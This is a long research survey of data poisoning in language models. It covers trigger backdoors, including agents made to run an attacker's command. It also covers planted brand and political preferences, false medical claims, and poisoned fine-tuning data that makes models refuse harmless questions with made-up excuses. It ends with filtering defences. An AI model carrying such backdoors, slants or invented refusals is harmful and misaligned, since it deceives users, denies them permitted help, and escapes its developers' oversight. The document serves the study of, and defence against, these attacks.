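Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor slowly. In one test, Souly and colleagues gave Pythia five batches of planted documents near the end of its pretraining, then finished the pretraining with about 1,000 batches of clean data. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches. On such a curve, the rate falls about as much between the 10th and 100th batches as between the 100th and 1,000th.

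Three other Pythia models all started with almost perfect attack success but lost the backdoor at different speeds. In one model, attack success fell faster than in another at first but was higher later. Souly and colleagues don't draw a general rule from three models, and nobody yet knows how much clean text would be enough to remove a backdoor.

Clean training also made the backdoor harder to find by trying phrases similar to the trigger. Just after poisoning, such phrases sometimes activated the backdoor. This soon became rare during clean training, while the backdoor itself faded slowly. General tests of ability wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, as the poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight of them.

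The planted documents for the 72 models were spread over the whole of training, so these models had no such recovery period. Developers increasingly end pretraining with a stage that gives more weight to high-quality text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* notes that this stage's effect on planted behaviour is unknown.

Fine-tuning can remove a backdoor much faster if the training examples happen to oppose the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and attack success dropped almost to zero. But a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor has no reason to write examples that counteract it so directly. Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor survived ordinary fine-tuning in models with up to 7 billion parameters, although they had planted it at a rate of 0.1%, which is far more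 than 250 documents. The 72 models had no fine-tuning, so we don't know how often a 250-document backdoor would reach a finished chatbot.

### Can 250 documents corrupt any model?

Press reports often turned the result into a claim about every model. Fortune (2025) wrote that the same small number of files affected small models and "the largest models on the market". TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* extended the claim to "even today's most advanced LLMs". Two of the researchers, Davies and Gal (2025), also wrote in a notice published under the paper's title that 250 documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". That is true of the models they trained, but a casual reader will take it more broadly. Anthropic more carefully wrote that it was unclear how far the trend would hold in larger models or for more complex behaviours.

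The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 0.26 trillion tokens, while commercial models are trained on trillions. There appears to be no published replication on a larger model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same objection about scale and adds that producing gibberish is a much simpler task than, say, secretly sending out a user's data. Although it is an extrapolation, the flat trend from 600 million to 13 billion parameters is a reason to expect larger models to be vulnerable too, and I give it more weight than the hope that size brings safety.

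Length also matters. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments that Graf and colleagues planted averaged 37.5 words, so 250 surviving comments would contain far less planted text. Nobody has tested whether that would be enough to make a model fail on a phrase.

Anthropic also argues that the finding helps attackers less than it seems to, because their main difficulty has always been getting any of their text into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

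For estimating exposure to a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish after a rare trigger, 250 planted documents is a reasonable working figure. It doesn't apply to a promoted message with no trigger. Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning largely removed such messages from their larger models.

### What experiments on agents add

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, from October 2026, reports on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands or using other software. These agents learned during pretraining to run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then trained them further on clean data in three stages.

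At a poison rate of 0.1%, or about half a million documents, the backdoor survived all three stages. The largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string. For single attempts, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. The first stage of clean fine-tuning, which taught the model the format of a conversation, raised the 32-attempt rate for the file-path trigger from 30.2% to 92.0%. Testing only the base model could therefore miss most of the danger.

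Smaller doses were far less effective. With 250 documents, no model at any of the three sizes ran the command after later training, and with 2,500 the highest final rate was 1.4%. Even 50,000 documents gave erratic results with the rare-string trigger: 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. Each low-dose figure comes from a single run, and the models trained on different amounts of clean text, so the figures don't show how the required dose grows. Still, they suggest that 250 documents would probably not be enough for a behaviour like this one.

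## What happens when planted claims compete with correct ones

Unlike a rare trigger phrase, a promoted message competes with other training documents on the same question, most of which may give a different answer. The answer a model learns depends on how many documents support each one and on whether the false documents agree with each other.

### A model that only copies frequencies

Training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data. Suppose answer *i* follows a certain question in a fraction *f* of the documents, and the model gives it probability *p*. The average loss on the answer is

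$$-\sum_i f_i \log p_i$$

which is lowest when every *p* equals its *f*. A model that learned nothing more than this would have no preference for the truth.

If half the documents give the true answer and the rest divide evenly among *N* different errors, such a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.5/*N*. With ten different errors, each gets 0.05, so the true answer is ten times as probable as any one error. If all the wrong documents make the same error, it and the true answer each get 0.5.

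Honest mistakes tend to be spread over many wrong answers, while an attacker can repeat a single one. Suppose 900 pages give the year a bridge opened. 600 give the right year, and the other 300 are split evenly among 30 wrong years. An attacker then adds 100 pages that all give the same new false year. A model that learned these proportions would give that year a probability of 10%, ten times that of any honest mistake, and the right year 60%. A chatbot that always picks the most probable answer would get the year right. One that picks at random in proportion to the probabilities would give the attacker's year to about one user in ten. The attacker would need more than 600 pages to make the false year the most probable answer. But if only five honest pages mention the bridge, and all are right, six planted pages are enough.

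### Errors that agree and errors that vary

Real models copy frequencies, but they also learn patterns that connect one document to another. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether this gives correct answers an advantage. The training data contained 5,000 maths problems, each given once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the data, while in another a single false rule produced every error for a given type of problem.

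Krestnikov scored each model by the correct solution's share of the probability:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error-making program could have written, so a model that only copied frequencies would score 50%.

When the errors in its training data were random, a model with 86 million parameters slightly favoured correct solutions, preferring them to false ones 59.0% of the time. When the errors followed a single rule, it showed no preference for correct solutions, with a rate of 48.8%, or 49.3% on problems where the correct and false solutions were equally long.

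Three smaller models, with 3.5 to 26 million parameters, scored below 50% even with random errors, though the measure is unreliable at the smallest sizes. In a related test, a 3.5-million-parameter model that had seen no errors still put about a third of the probability on wrong answers. Krestnikov got clearer results from larger models of a different design, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, trained on a larger set of problems. They scored between 54.5% and 56.8% with random errors and between 49.3% and 50.7% with a single false rule, so greater size didn't help them reject consistent errors.

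The contrast is sharper when wrong solutions outnumber correct ones. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one 36.1%, compared with the 20% expected if it had copied frequencies. The four errors averaged at most 16% each. In other runs, where 80% of the solutions followed one false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. When 60% followed the false rule, it did so in 72% of pairs.

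The type of error also affected the models' written answers. After training on data that was half wrong, the 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of new problems if the errors had been random and 35.5% if they had followed a rule. A model that picks its most probable answer does better whenever the wrong answers split the remaining probability, so this result doesn't prove a preference for truth. Users still benefit from the split because they get more correct answers.

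Krestnikov also tried a pattern that was harder to spot. The wrong answers varied from problem to problem, but the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten fixed amounts went into the error. The correct solution's share then fell to between 43.1% and 44.7% in the larger models. But a 474-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a share of 65.1% when the only rival was the wrong answer that the pattern called for. Krestnikov can't tell whether the models moved towards the false pattern or became less sure of the correct answer.

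A consistent false rule doesn't always do as well as the correct rule. When one false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the remaining steps correct, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 55.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

The 86-million-parameter model looked far more truthful when the test compared the correct solution with only the one wrong solution in the training data. It preferred the correct one in 87.4% of pairs because it couldn't predict which random error would appear and spread its probability over many of them, leaving little for each. The first version of the paper relied on comparisons like this. Going from one false rule to two had raised the score from 47% to 79%, which Krestnikov took as evidence about how models reject errors. On the better measure the share hardly moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%, and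 Krestnikov withdrew the claim. An auditor who tests a model on the truth and one randomly chosen falsehood can make the same mistake.

Most of this evidence concerns synthetic maths, and it comes from a single author, Krestnikov, who makes no claims about commercial models. One test used ordinary prose instead. Krestnikov trained models on a mixture of true and altered versions of 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, with every "France" changed to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo" in the altered versions. The models favoured the true paragraph in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they showed no bias against a consistent falsehood in prose either. The number of wrong pages on a subject is therefore a poor guide to the risk. A hundred pages that repeat one claim, like those produced by mass publishers such as the Pravda network, may do more harm than a thousand with assorted mistakes.

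### Style and earlier knowledge

The style of a text, as well as how often a claim appears, influences which claim a model learns. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models on texts that contradicted each other. The models learned faster from formal text and text with fewer spelling errors, and when facts conflicted, they favoured those from the more formal or better-spelled text. This held across several models and languages and was stronger in larger models.

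Li and colleagues attribute the preference to the model learning to favour texts with a certain feature when other texts with that feature usually agree with most of the data. The researchers could create or erase preferences by changing how often texts with a given feature agreed with the majority. The model therefore seems to learn to treat formal style as a sign of reliability, and an attacker can imitate that style. This supports the earlier concern about rewriting crawled pages in encyclopedic prose.

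Planted text may also have to overcome what a model has already learned. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports on pretrained models that were then pretrained further on partly false text. They preferred the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases at a poison ratio of 10%, and in 27% to 33% at a ratio of 50%. Both results are below the poison ratio, probably because the models' earlier training still favoured the correct answers.

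A model could keep its correct answer through much of the training and then switch abruptly between one saved copy and the next. When all the new text was false, a visible shift appeared after about 100,000 tokens. Models didn't always switch their answer for every form of a question. One model answered "puck" however the researchers asked before poisoning, but afterward it answered "ball" when they asked directly or in a true-or-false format. An auditor who uses only one format could miss such a change.

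A well-known fact should be harder to displace than an obscure one because many more documents support it. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which studies how deeply models absorb false facts inserted by researchers, starts from this expectation. Its test claims range from false news about a golfer's career to the statement that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A planted claim about a small company or a minor official may have only a handful of accurate pages against it, so an attacker needs far less text to compete.

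### Rival brands in trained models

Graf and colleagues measured how planted comments affect models trained from scratch on web text. They planted text that favoured the first company in each of three rival pairs (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna). Most such comparisons have no correct answer, so the planted text competes with the mix of praise and criticism already on the web.

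The researchers wrote 60 short questions and answers by hand for each pair, giving reasons for the preference such as safety, cost or comfort. They planted 40 and held back the other 20 to test whether the preference carried over to new wording. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual amount. Planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

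Graf and colleagues scored the held-back pairs with the swapped-name comparison described earlier. Since each answer has only one alternative, the test avoids the splitting problem that misled Krestnikov. The table shows the rise in percentage points over a clean model of the same size. They report only poison rates, so we calculated the numbers of planted tokens shown in brackets.

| Parameters | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted | 0.1%, after fine-tuning |
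|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 (26,000) | +9.5 (260,000) | +18.6 (2.6 million) | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 (60,000) | +16.0 (600,000) | +20.1 (6 million) | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 (104,000) | +15.1 (1.04 million) | +19.6 (10.4 million) | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 (284,000) | +17.6 (2.8 million) | +20.7 (28 million) | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 (520,000) | +18.7 (5.2 million) | +19.0 (52 million) | +2.6 |

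Before fine-tuning, the effect leveled off at around 20 points. In the largest model, ten times as much planted text added only 0.3 points. Even with the most planted text, the models preferred the rival brand in more than a quarter of the test pairs.

### Planted tokens or their share of the data

A model with a lower poison rate can still see more planted tokens if it trains on more text. The 65-million-parameter model with a poison rate of 0.01% had 260,000 planted tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. The 1.3-billion-parameter model had a poison rate of 0.001%, but it trained on 20 times as much text, so it had 520,000 planted tokens. It shifted by 11.2 points.

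Two closer matches show the same pattern. The smallest model at a rate of 0.01% had nearly as many planted tokens as the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001%, and the two shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, respectively. At ten times those rates, the same models had 2.6 and 2.8 million planted tokens and shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. Across all 15 base models, the shift almost always rises with the number of planted tokens, but it rises less consistently with the rate. At the lowest rate alone, the shift ranges from 3.0 to 11.2 points.

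This suggests that the amount of planted text predicts a brand preference better than its share of the data, at least over this range. This is surprising because a bigger dataset should contain more honest text to compete with the promoted message. Larger models learn faster, which may make up for the extra clean text, as with the gibberish backdoor. Varying the amount of clean text at a fixed model size would separate the two effects, but Graf and colleagues didn't do this.

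Adding correct text on the same subject may not weaken every planted behaviour. In a fine-tuning experiment on bird names, *Homeopathic Learning* compared two sets of clean examples. One used the modern names of the same birds that appeared in the planted examples, and the other used old names that are still current today. The planted trait appeared more often with the modern names in all 12 comparisons. However, the trait was a persona the model adopted, not a claim that the clean examples contradicted, so the result is only a reason not to assume that correct text always cancels false text.

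These doses are large for an attacker who posts comments. At about 50 tokens per comment, 520,000 tokens is roughly 10,400 surviving comments. Under the earlier 0.13% inclusion estimate, the attacker would have to try about 8 million pages, about 270,000 of which would allow comments. 250 comments would contain only 12,500 tokens, less than half the smallest dose in the table.

### What fine-tuning leaves behind

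The shift is much smaller in fine-tuned models, which are the ones users talk to. Graf and colleagues trained every model further on clean examples of conversations and safe behaviour. At 0.1%, this cut the shift in the 1.3-billion-parameter model from 19.0 points to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

In the largest model, the dose of planted text hardly mattered after fine-tuning. The shifts were 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points at the three doses, though the highest dose was a hundred times the lowest. On a test of 60 pairs, 2.6 points is less than two pairs, so the remaining effect may be small or due to chance. The format of the planted text made some difference. Text labelled as questions and answers left a shift of 2.2 points in the largest model and unlabelled text left none (−0.3), although all the formats had shifted it by 18 to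 19 points before fine-tuning. Unlabelled text would be the hardest for a filter to recognise, so an attacker may have to choose between text that gets past the filter and text whose effect lasts.

Zhang and colleagues reached a more worrying conclusion in 2024. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them planted. The planted text covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. The factual answers were always wrong, for example that Europe is larger than Africa or that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. For each comparison, they planted answers to 40 questions and held back another 10 questions for testing.

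After fine-tuning and then preference training, the poisoned models still consistently favoured the planted side on both products and facts. One 7-billion-parameter model denied that Texas is larger than California and invented areas for both states to support its answer. Planted text can therefore affect a claim even when many ordinary pages contradict it.

Dose alone doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues put 100 million planted tokens in each model's training data, but spread them over many comparisons, or about a million tokens for each. The largest model in the newer study had 52 million tokens about a single pair of brands and still lost most of its preference. The studies also used different fine-tuning data and different planted text. Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs as chats, which may have helped the preference carry over, although the chats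 used the formats of five existing chatbots and not the format of their own models.

The conclusions also differ partly because Zhang and colleagues count any effect that is measurable after fine-tuning as persistent, however small. A reliable shift of 2.6 points would qualify. They also tested lower poison rates only on the gibberish backdoor, so their finding that 0.001% can be enough doesn't apply to beliefs.

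Graf and colleagues' result is the better guide to a simple brand preference in a small chatbot, because they used the more recent fine-tuning data and set a dose for each brand pair in their test. It doesn't show that larger chatbots would be free of such a preference, since their biggest model is less than a fifth the size of the biggest that Zhang and colleagues tested. A developer also can't assume that its own fine-tuning will remove a preference just because another fine-tuning recipe did.

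### False medical claims

A study by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* tested claims that could hurt people. The researchers put false medical information into a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet. NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the team works, says they wanted to find out whether medical models trained on unverified web text are open to deliberate poisoning.

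Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that researchers produced 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours. In one test, they replaced a million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, equivalent to about 2,000 articles of 500 tokens each. The model's harmful output rose by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that at this rate, over 7% of answers contained incorrect information, and that the poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects the planted text didn't target. The 7% figure includes any wrong answers a clean model would also give, so it doesn't measure the effect of the planted articles alone.

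The dose is close to the 1.04 million planted tokens that shifted the 260-million-parameter brand model by 15.1 points, but the two effects aren't comparable. The medical result is a smaller number, but it measures a change in the harmful text a model writes, which is closer to what a patient would read than the brand result's change in which of two sentences is more probable under the model.

TechSpot also quotes the researchers' estimate that attacking a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This assumes that the attacker must keep the rate at 0.001%, since it allows 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text. If the number of planted tokens matters more than their share, as the brand results suggest, fewer articles might be enough. Neither set of experiments tested a model that large, so the estimate could be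 too high or too low. The cost covers only writing the articles, not getting them past crawlers and filters.

General tests of ability didn't reveal the damage. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that describes the study, reports that the poisoned models' scores on standard language benchmarks were unchanged. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) also warns that broad benchmarks can miss the corruption of particular facts. A test with thousands of questions on subjects from law to physics may contain none about the vaccine an attacker targets.

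Alber and colleagues therefore checked what the models wrote, using a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between things such as drugs and diseases. The review gives a recall of 91.9%, meaning that the check caught about 92 of every 100 harmful responses, a precision of 81.3%, meaning that about 81 of every 100 responses it flagged were harmful, and a combined score, called F1, of 85.7%. These figures don't quite agree, since the recall and F1 score imply a precision nearer 80%. With either precision, nearly a fifth of the flagged responses were false alarms.

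The check works without knowledge of the planted articles, so it is useful to a hospital that buys a model and never sees its training data. However, it needs a trusted record of the facts. Medicine has such records for many questions, but no database can settle whether Citroen is a better brand than Renault. The check also doesn't change the model, so it has to run on every answer.

### Repetition in a prompt

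When a prompt contains conflicting claims, repeating one of them can also overcome a model's preference for reliable sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (*Whose Facts Win?*, 2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or product, and asked a multiple-choice question about the disputed detail. They attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models favoured government sources most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users.

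Repetition reversed the models' preference for the government's claim. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models preferred that user's claim. The average shift was 30.0 points, nearly as large as the 33.9 points when two different users each supplied a copy. But when one table named both users as its sources, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still preferred the government's claim. The second copy of the text caused most of the shift, since naming a second source without it had little effect.

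Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to answer the same way with and without the repeated table. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%.

These results are only indirect evidence that repeated pages would also outweigh competing ones in training. Schuster and colleagues put both claims in the same prompt and did not train the models on them. In training, the claims would appear in separate documents, and each would affect the model only through the changes it made to the parameters. The facts were also invented, so the models had no earlier knowledge that could contradict the repeated claim. The results apply more directly to retrieval, where a search can put several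 copies of one false page into the same prompt.

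## Poisoned fine-tuning examples that promote a name or cause refusals

Fine-tuning on clean examples removed most of the planted brand preference from the larger models that Graf and colleagues trained. A developer loses that protection when the fine-tuning data itself contains planted examples. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added ten planted examples to 1,000 ordinary ones. With the attacker's most effective choice of content, 11 of their 12 models included that content in more than 70% of their poems.

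### Why a few examples go a long way

The ten examples contained about 3,000 of the 171,000 training tokens, or 1.8%. Each model trained on the whole dataset six times, so it processed about 18,000 planted tokens. In the pretraining experiments on rival brands, 26,000 planted tokens shifted the smallest model's preference by only 3 points. The two measures aren't comparable, but the gap between the results is wide enough to need an explanation.

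One likely reason is that a planted fine-tuning example is a request followed by a response, like the conversations in which the behaviour will later appear. Developers also often calculate the training loss on the response alone, which concentrates the learning on the part the attacker wrote. When Sun and colleagues calculated the loss on the request as well, the average attack success rate fell from 38.6% to 17.7%.

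The small size of the dataset may matter less than it seems to. Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of poisoned examples to plant a trigger phrase whatever the size of the fine-tuning set, and the planted poems had just as little competition from ordinary examples. The 1,000 ordinary examples came from 20 other kinds of task, so the planted poems were the only poems in the training data. Hundreds of unpoisoned poems might weaken the effect, but the main experiments didn't include any.

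Developers get fine-tuning examples from several kinds of outsiders. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) describes a contractor who is paid to write or label examples, and a publisher who promotes a poisoned dataset until developers adopt it. Wan and colleagues add ordinary users, because OpenAI has trained models on its customers' prompts. If the developer writes the answers to those prompts, a user controls only the prompts, which is enough for some attacks.

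### Making a model mention a brand

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes a brand-name attack and a refusal attack. For both, the researchers fine-tuned open OPT models with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on 52,000 request-response pairs, after replacing the responses in 1% to 10% of the pairs (520 to 5,200 examples). In the brand-name attack, the new responses were fluent and on topic but mentioned McDonald's.

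Models trained on more planted examples named McDonald's more often in response to a separate set of about 15,000 human-written requests. One model put it first in a list of Sweden's most famous companies. Inserting the name at random places in existing responses had less effect. The researchers also tried a rare restaurant name, a web link and an invented brand, and the method worked best with the invented brand.

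Sun and colleagues found the opposite tendency. Their models picked up "birds" and "1997", which are very common on the web, more readily than "Guatemala" or "Michael Jackson". They tested only four words, each of a different kind, so they couldn't separate the effect of how common a word is from the effect of what kind of word it is. The invented brand still shows that a name can be easy to plant without having appeared on the web before.

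The 2023 study also reported almost no loss of general ability, but its models were too weak for this to mean much. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 25.39% before poisoning and 25.36% after. Both scores are about what guessing would give. *PoisonForge* is better evidence because its models can do such tests. Across three of them, the poisoned models' scores differed from the originals' by 1.0 percentage point on average and never by more than 3.4.

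Attackers can also plant names in preference data, which consists of requests with two responses each, one marked as better. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, altered 3% of the pairs in one such dataset. They inserted a target (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration) into the preferred response and added a short everyday question to the request as a trigger. They then trained 22 open models and measured how much more often each one mentioned the target after the trigger than a clean model did. Averaged over the four targets, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 in Qwen-1.5-14B.

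A low score with one name and one trigger doesn't show that a model is resistant, because scores in this benchmark can change greatly with either. Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla only 5.6 points more often with the standard trigger, but 96.6 points more often with a different one. For Llama-2-7B, the increase was 4.3 points with the Tesla examples and 95.9 points with the Trump examples.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve for each model and target. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, it is

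$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where *f* is the share of responses that mention Tesla and *r* is the poison rate. With natural logarithms, a rate of 3% gives 4.5%, close to the measured increase. They conclude that even a minimal amount of planted data can change a model substantially, but their formula implies something closer to the opposite. Going from no planted data to 0.1% raises *f* only from 0.060% to 0.070%, whereas going from 3% to 4% multiplies it by about four. The curves are also rough. For the same model and Trump, the formula gives a share of 189% at a rate of 3%, which is impossible.

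### Attaching an opinion to a phrase or a topic

In the James Bond experiments, Wan and colleagues needed only 100 falsely labelled examples to make a 3-billion-parameter model classify as positive 92.8% of hostile texts that mentioned the name. They could also make the model treat the phrase "this talentless actor" as praise. Most of their tests made a phrase a positive signal. When they reversed the labels to make James Bond a negative signal, the error rate was 81%.

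The attack still worked when every planted example had the correct label. The researchers used favourable texts, labelled as such, that a model was likely to misread as hostile. The error rate was 55.6% with 100 of these examples and 77.6% with 400. A user who supplies only prompts can therefore be a threat, because a developer who writes correct answers to those prompts completes the planted examples for the attacker.

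These experiments measured how models label text, but a model that labels a hostile review "positive" won't necessarily praise James Bond when asked about him. Yan and colleagues measured what models write. Their attack, called virtual prompt injection, makes a model respond to a chosen topic as if the prompt contained a hidden instruction. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, an early open chatbot, on 52,000 examples, 520 of which paired a request about one topic with a subtly hostile answer. They then gave the model 200 new open-ended requests on that topic.

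| Topic | Negative answers, clean Alpaca | With 520 planted examples | Commercial model openly instructed to be negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

The last column gives a rough upper limit on how negative these answers could become, since a question such as which president Biden served under leaves little room for hostility. The planted examples nearly reached that limit, and doubling their number did not make the answers more negative. Far fewer examples also had an effect. With 26 planted examples, 26% of the answers about Biden were negative, and with 52 the share was 40%.

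Concentrating the poisoned examples on the topic made the attack much more effective. When Yan and colleagues instead used the method from the McDonald's experiments, which alters answers to randomly chosen requests, only 10.5% of the model's answers about Biden were negative with the same number of examples. They suggest that OpenAI was the easiest target because the model had seen less text about it in pretraining than about abortion. This fits the expectation that obscure facts are easier to displace than famous ones, but three topics are too few to establish it.

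Models stronger than Alpaca also proved susceptible. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) mixed up to 100 hostile answers about Biden with passages from books to make a set of 5,000 examples. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which screens for harmful training. The service blocked the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned a significant bias. Bowen and colleagues present this as a case without an attacker, in which a company's collection of news articles happens to lean one way. An auditor who finds such a slant therefore can't assume that someone planted it.

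### Refusals and useless answers

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* planted refusals by fine-tuning models on responses that declined a harmless request and gave a reason suited to it. The poisoned models then made up new excuses for new questions of a kind that clean models answered. One declined to name the largest state in the US, saying it had no access to the internet. Another said it couldn't help with a broken air conditioner because it had no access to the appliance.

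Varying the excuses was important. When the researchers used one stock refusal for every planted example, the models gave fewer refusals with a reason as more examples were planted. Users are also more likely to notice a model that repeats the same sentence.

Planted refusals may be easier to screen out than planted names. When GPT-4 rated responses out of ten, ordinary ones averaged 8.07, those with the brand name 7.95, and the refusals 4.36. A reviewer who knows that a question is harmless will see that a refusal doesn't answer it, but will find it much harder to object to a passing mention of a restaurant chain.

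Wan and colleagues tested a cruder way to make a model withhold answers. They planted training examples that paired a name with worthless output. The model then failed at tasks it had not seen in training, such as rewriting a question, whenever the text contained that name. Its answers to such text averaged two characters, compared with 27 for a clean model. Without the name, the poisoned model scored slightly higher than the clean one (47.4 against 46.2), so it would have passed an ordinary test.

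This attack depended heavily on access to many datasets. With 756 planted examples in two training tasks, average scores fell by 10.6 points when the name appeared, only slightly more than the 8.1 points a clean model lost. Spreading the same number of examples over 36 tasks lowered scores by 43 to 46 points. For a developer who pools hundreds of datasets, one contributor with many submissions is therefore a greater risk than one bad dataset, at least for this kind of damage.

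Poisoned preference data can also make answers worse. Fu and colleagues reversed the preference in 5% of the pairs in a second dataset, so that the less helpful response counted as the better one when a trigger was present. A separate scoring model rated the triggered answers 21 to 58 points lower for helpfulness than a clean model's, depending on which model was poisoned. The same method aimed at honesty lowered that score by less than 12 points in every model. Unhelpfulness seems much easier to plant than dishonesty, though a model, not people, assigned both scores.

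Phrases that were not in the planted data can also trigger the behaviour. In one experiment, the poisoned pairs gave the year as 2024 or 2025, and the clean pairs gave it as 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8B then gave poor answers for 2026 and 2027 too, with helpfulness scores of 28 and 32, compared with 63 for earlier years. An auditor is therefore slightly more likely to set off the behaviour by accident.

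None of these later studies repeats the test of polite, varied refusals, so the evidence for that attack comes mainly from the small OPT models. It isn't enough to estimate the risk to a current chatbot precisely.

### Content tied to a kind of request

*PoisonForge* tests task-level poisoning, which needs no trigger phrase. Sun and colleagues tested models from five families, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on three tasks: writing a poem from a title, a narrative from a list of facts, and a story from a short summary.

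The content was a year, a location, an animal or a person's name. In fixed mode, every planted response contained the same item, such as "Guatemala". In category mode, each contained a member of a class, such as a country in Central America. The more effective mode depended on the content. With five mentions in each planted poem, category mode succeeded in 77.9% of poems when the content was a year, compared with 64.5% for fixed mode. When the content was a person's name, category mode succeeded in only 12.7%, compared with 50.4% for fixed mode.

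The models learned a rule about years but not about names. The ten planted poems contained seven different years, but the models used 39 on average, and 82% of the years in their output did not appear in the planted poems. They mostly repeated two or three names from the examples. An auditor who looks for one suspicious word could easily miss a model that puts a different year into every poem.

The average success rate across all settings was 38.8% for poems, 22.0% for stories and 12.3% for narratives. The request for a poem was about three words long, while the others averaged 35 and 56 words, and a detailed request probably leaves less room for extra content. Longer responses were also harder to poison. With a single mention of a fixed item, success fell from 33.7% for poems of 100 words to 11.4% for poems of 1,000 words. A short answer to an open request therefore seems more vulnerable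 than a long report written to a detailed brief, although all three tasks involve creative writing and nobody has checked whether this holds for, say, product recommendations.

The number of mentions also had a strong influence. Planted poems that mentioned a fixed item once led to 26.0% success, and those that mentioned it five times led to 57.7%. The effect of ten examples therefore depends on how many mentions each one contains.

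On other tasks, the planted content appeared in only 0.47% of responses. In fixed mode, the planted item was in capital letters, and a person reading ten poems with GUATEMALA in them would notice. Sun and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they describe the planted examples as indistinguishable from ordinary ones. In *Localize-and-Detect*, they later planted whole sentences to test a method for finding such behaviour in a finished model.

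### Training choices that weaken the effect

A developer can reduce the effect without knowing what the attacker planted. A model takes longer to learn a falsely labelled example than an ordinary one, so its loss on that example stays high for a while. Wan and colleagues therefore trained a model for two epochs (complete passes through the data), then removed the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss. This removed half of the 100 planted examples. A new model trained on the rest had an error rate of 35.2% on hostile James Bond texts, and its accuracy on ordinary text was 3.0% lower.

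The training set had about 5,000 examples, so the developer would discard roughly 315 to catch 50 planted examples. The developer also has to use a model at the right stage of training. To catch half of the planted examples, the researchers would have had to discard 53.2% of the data with a model trained for six epochs, which had already learned those examples, and 22.4% with an untrained model.

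A filter that removes high-loss examples can catch wrong labels, but it would probably keep the machine-written refusals in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, which had slightly lower perplexity than the honest responses. A filter that rates quality could do better on slanted answers. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT score every training example and dropped those with low scores, which removed most of the planted examples in most of their tests. This reduced negative answers about Biden and OpenAI to about the level of a clean model, but worked less well for abortion. Telling the trained model to avoid bias had almost no effect on the opinions it expressed.

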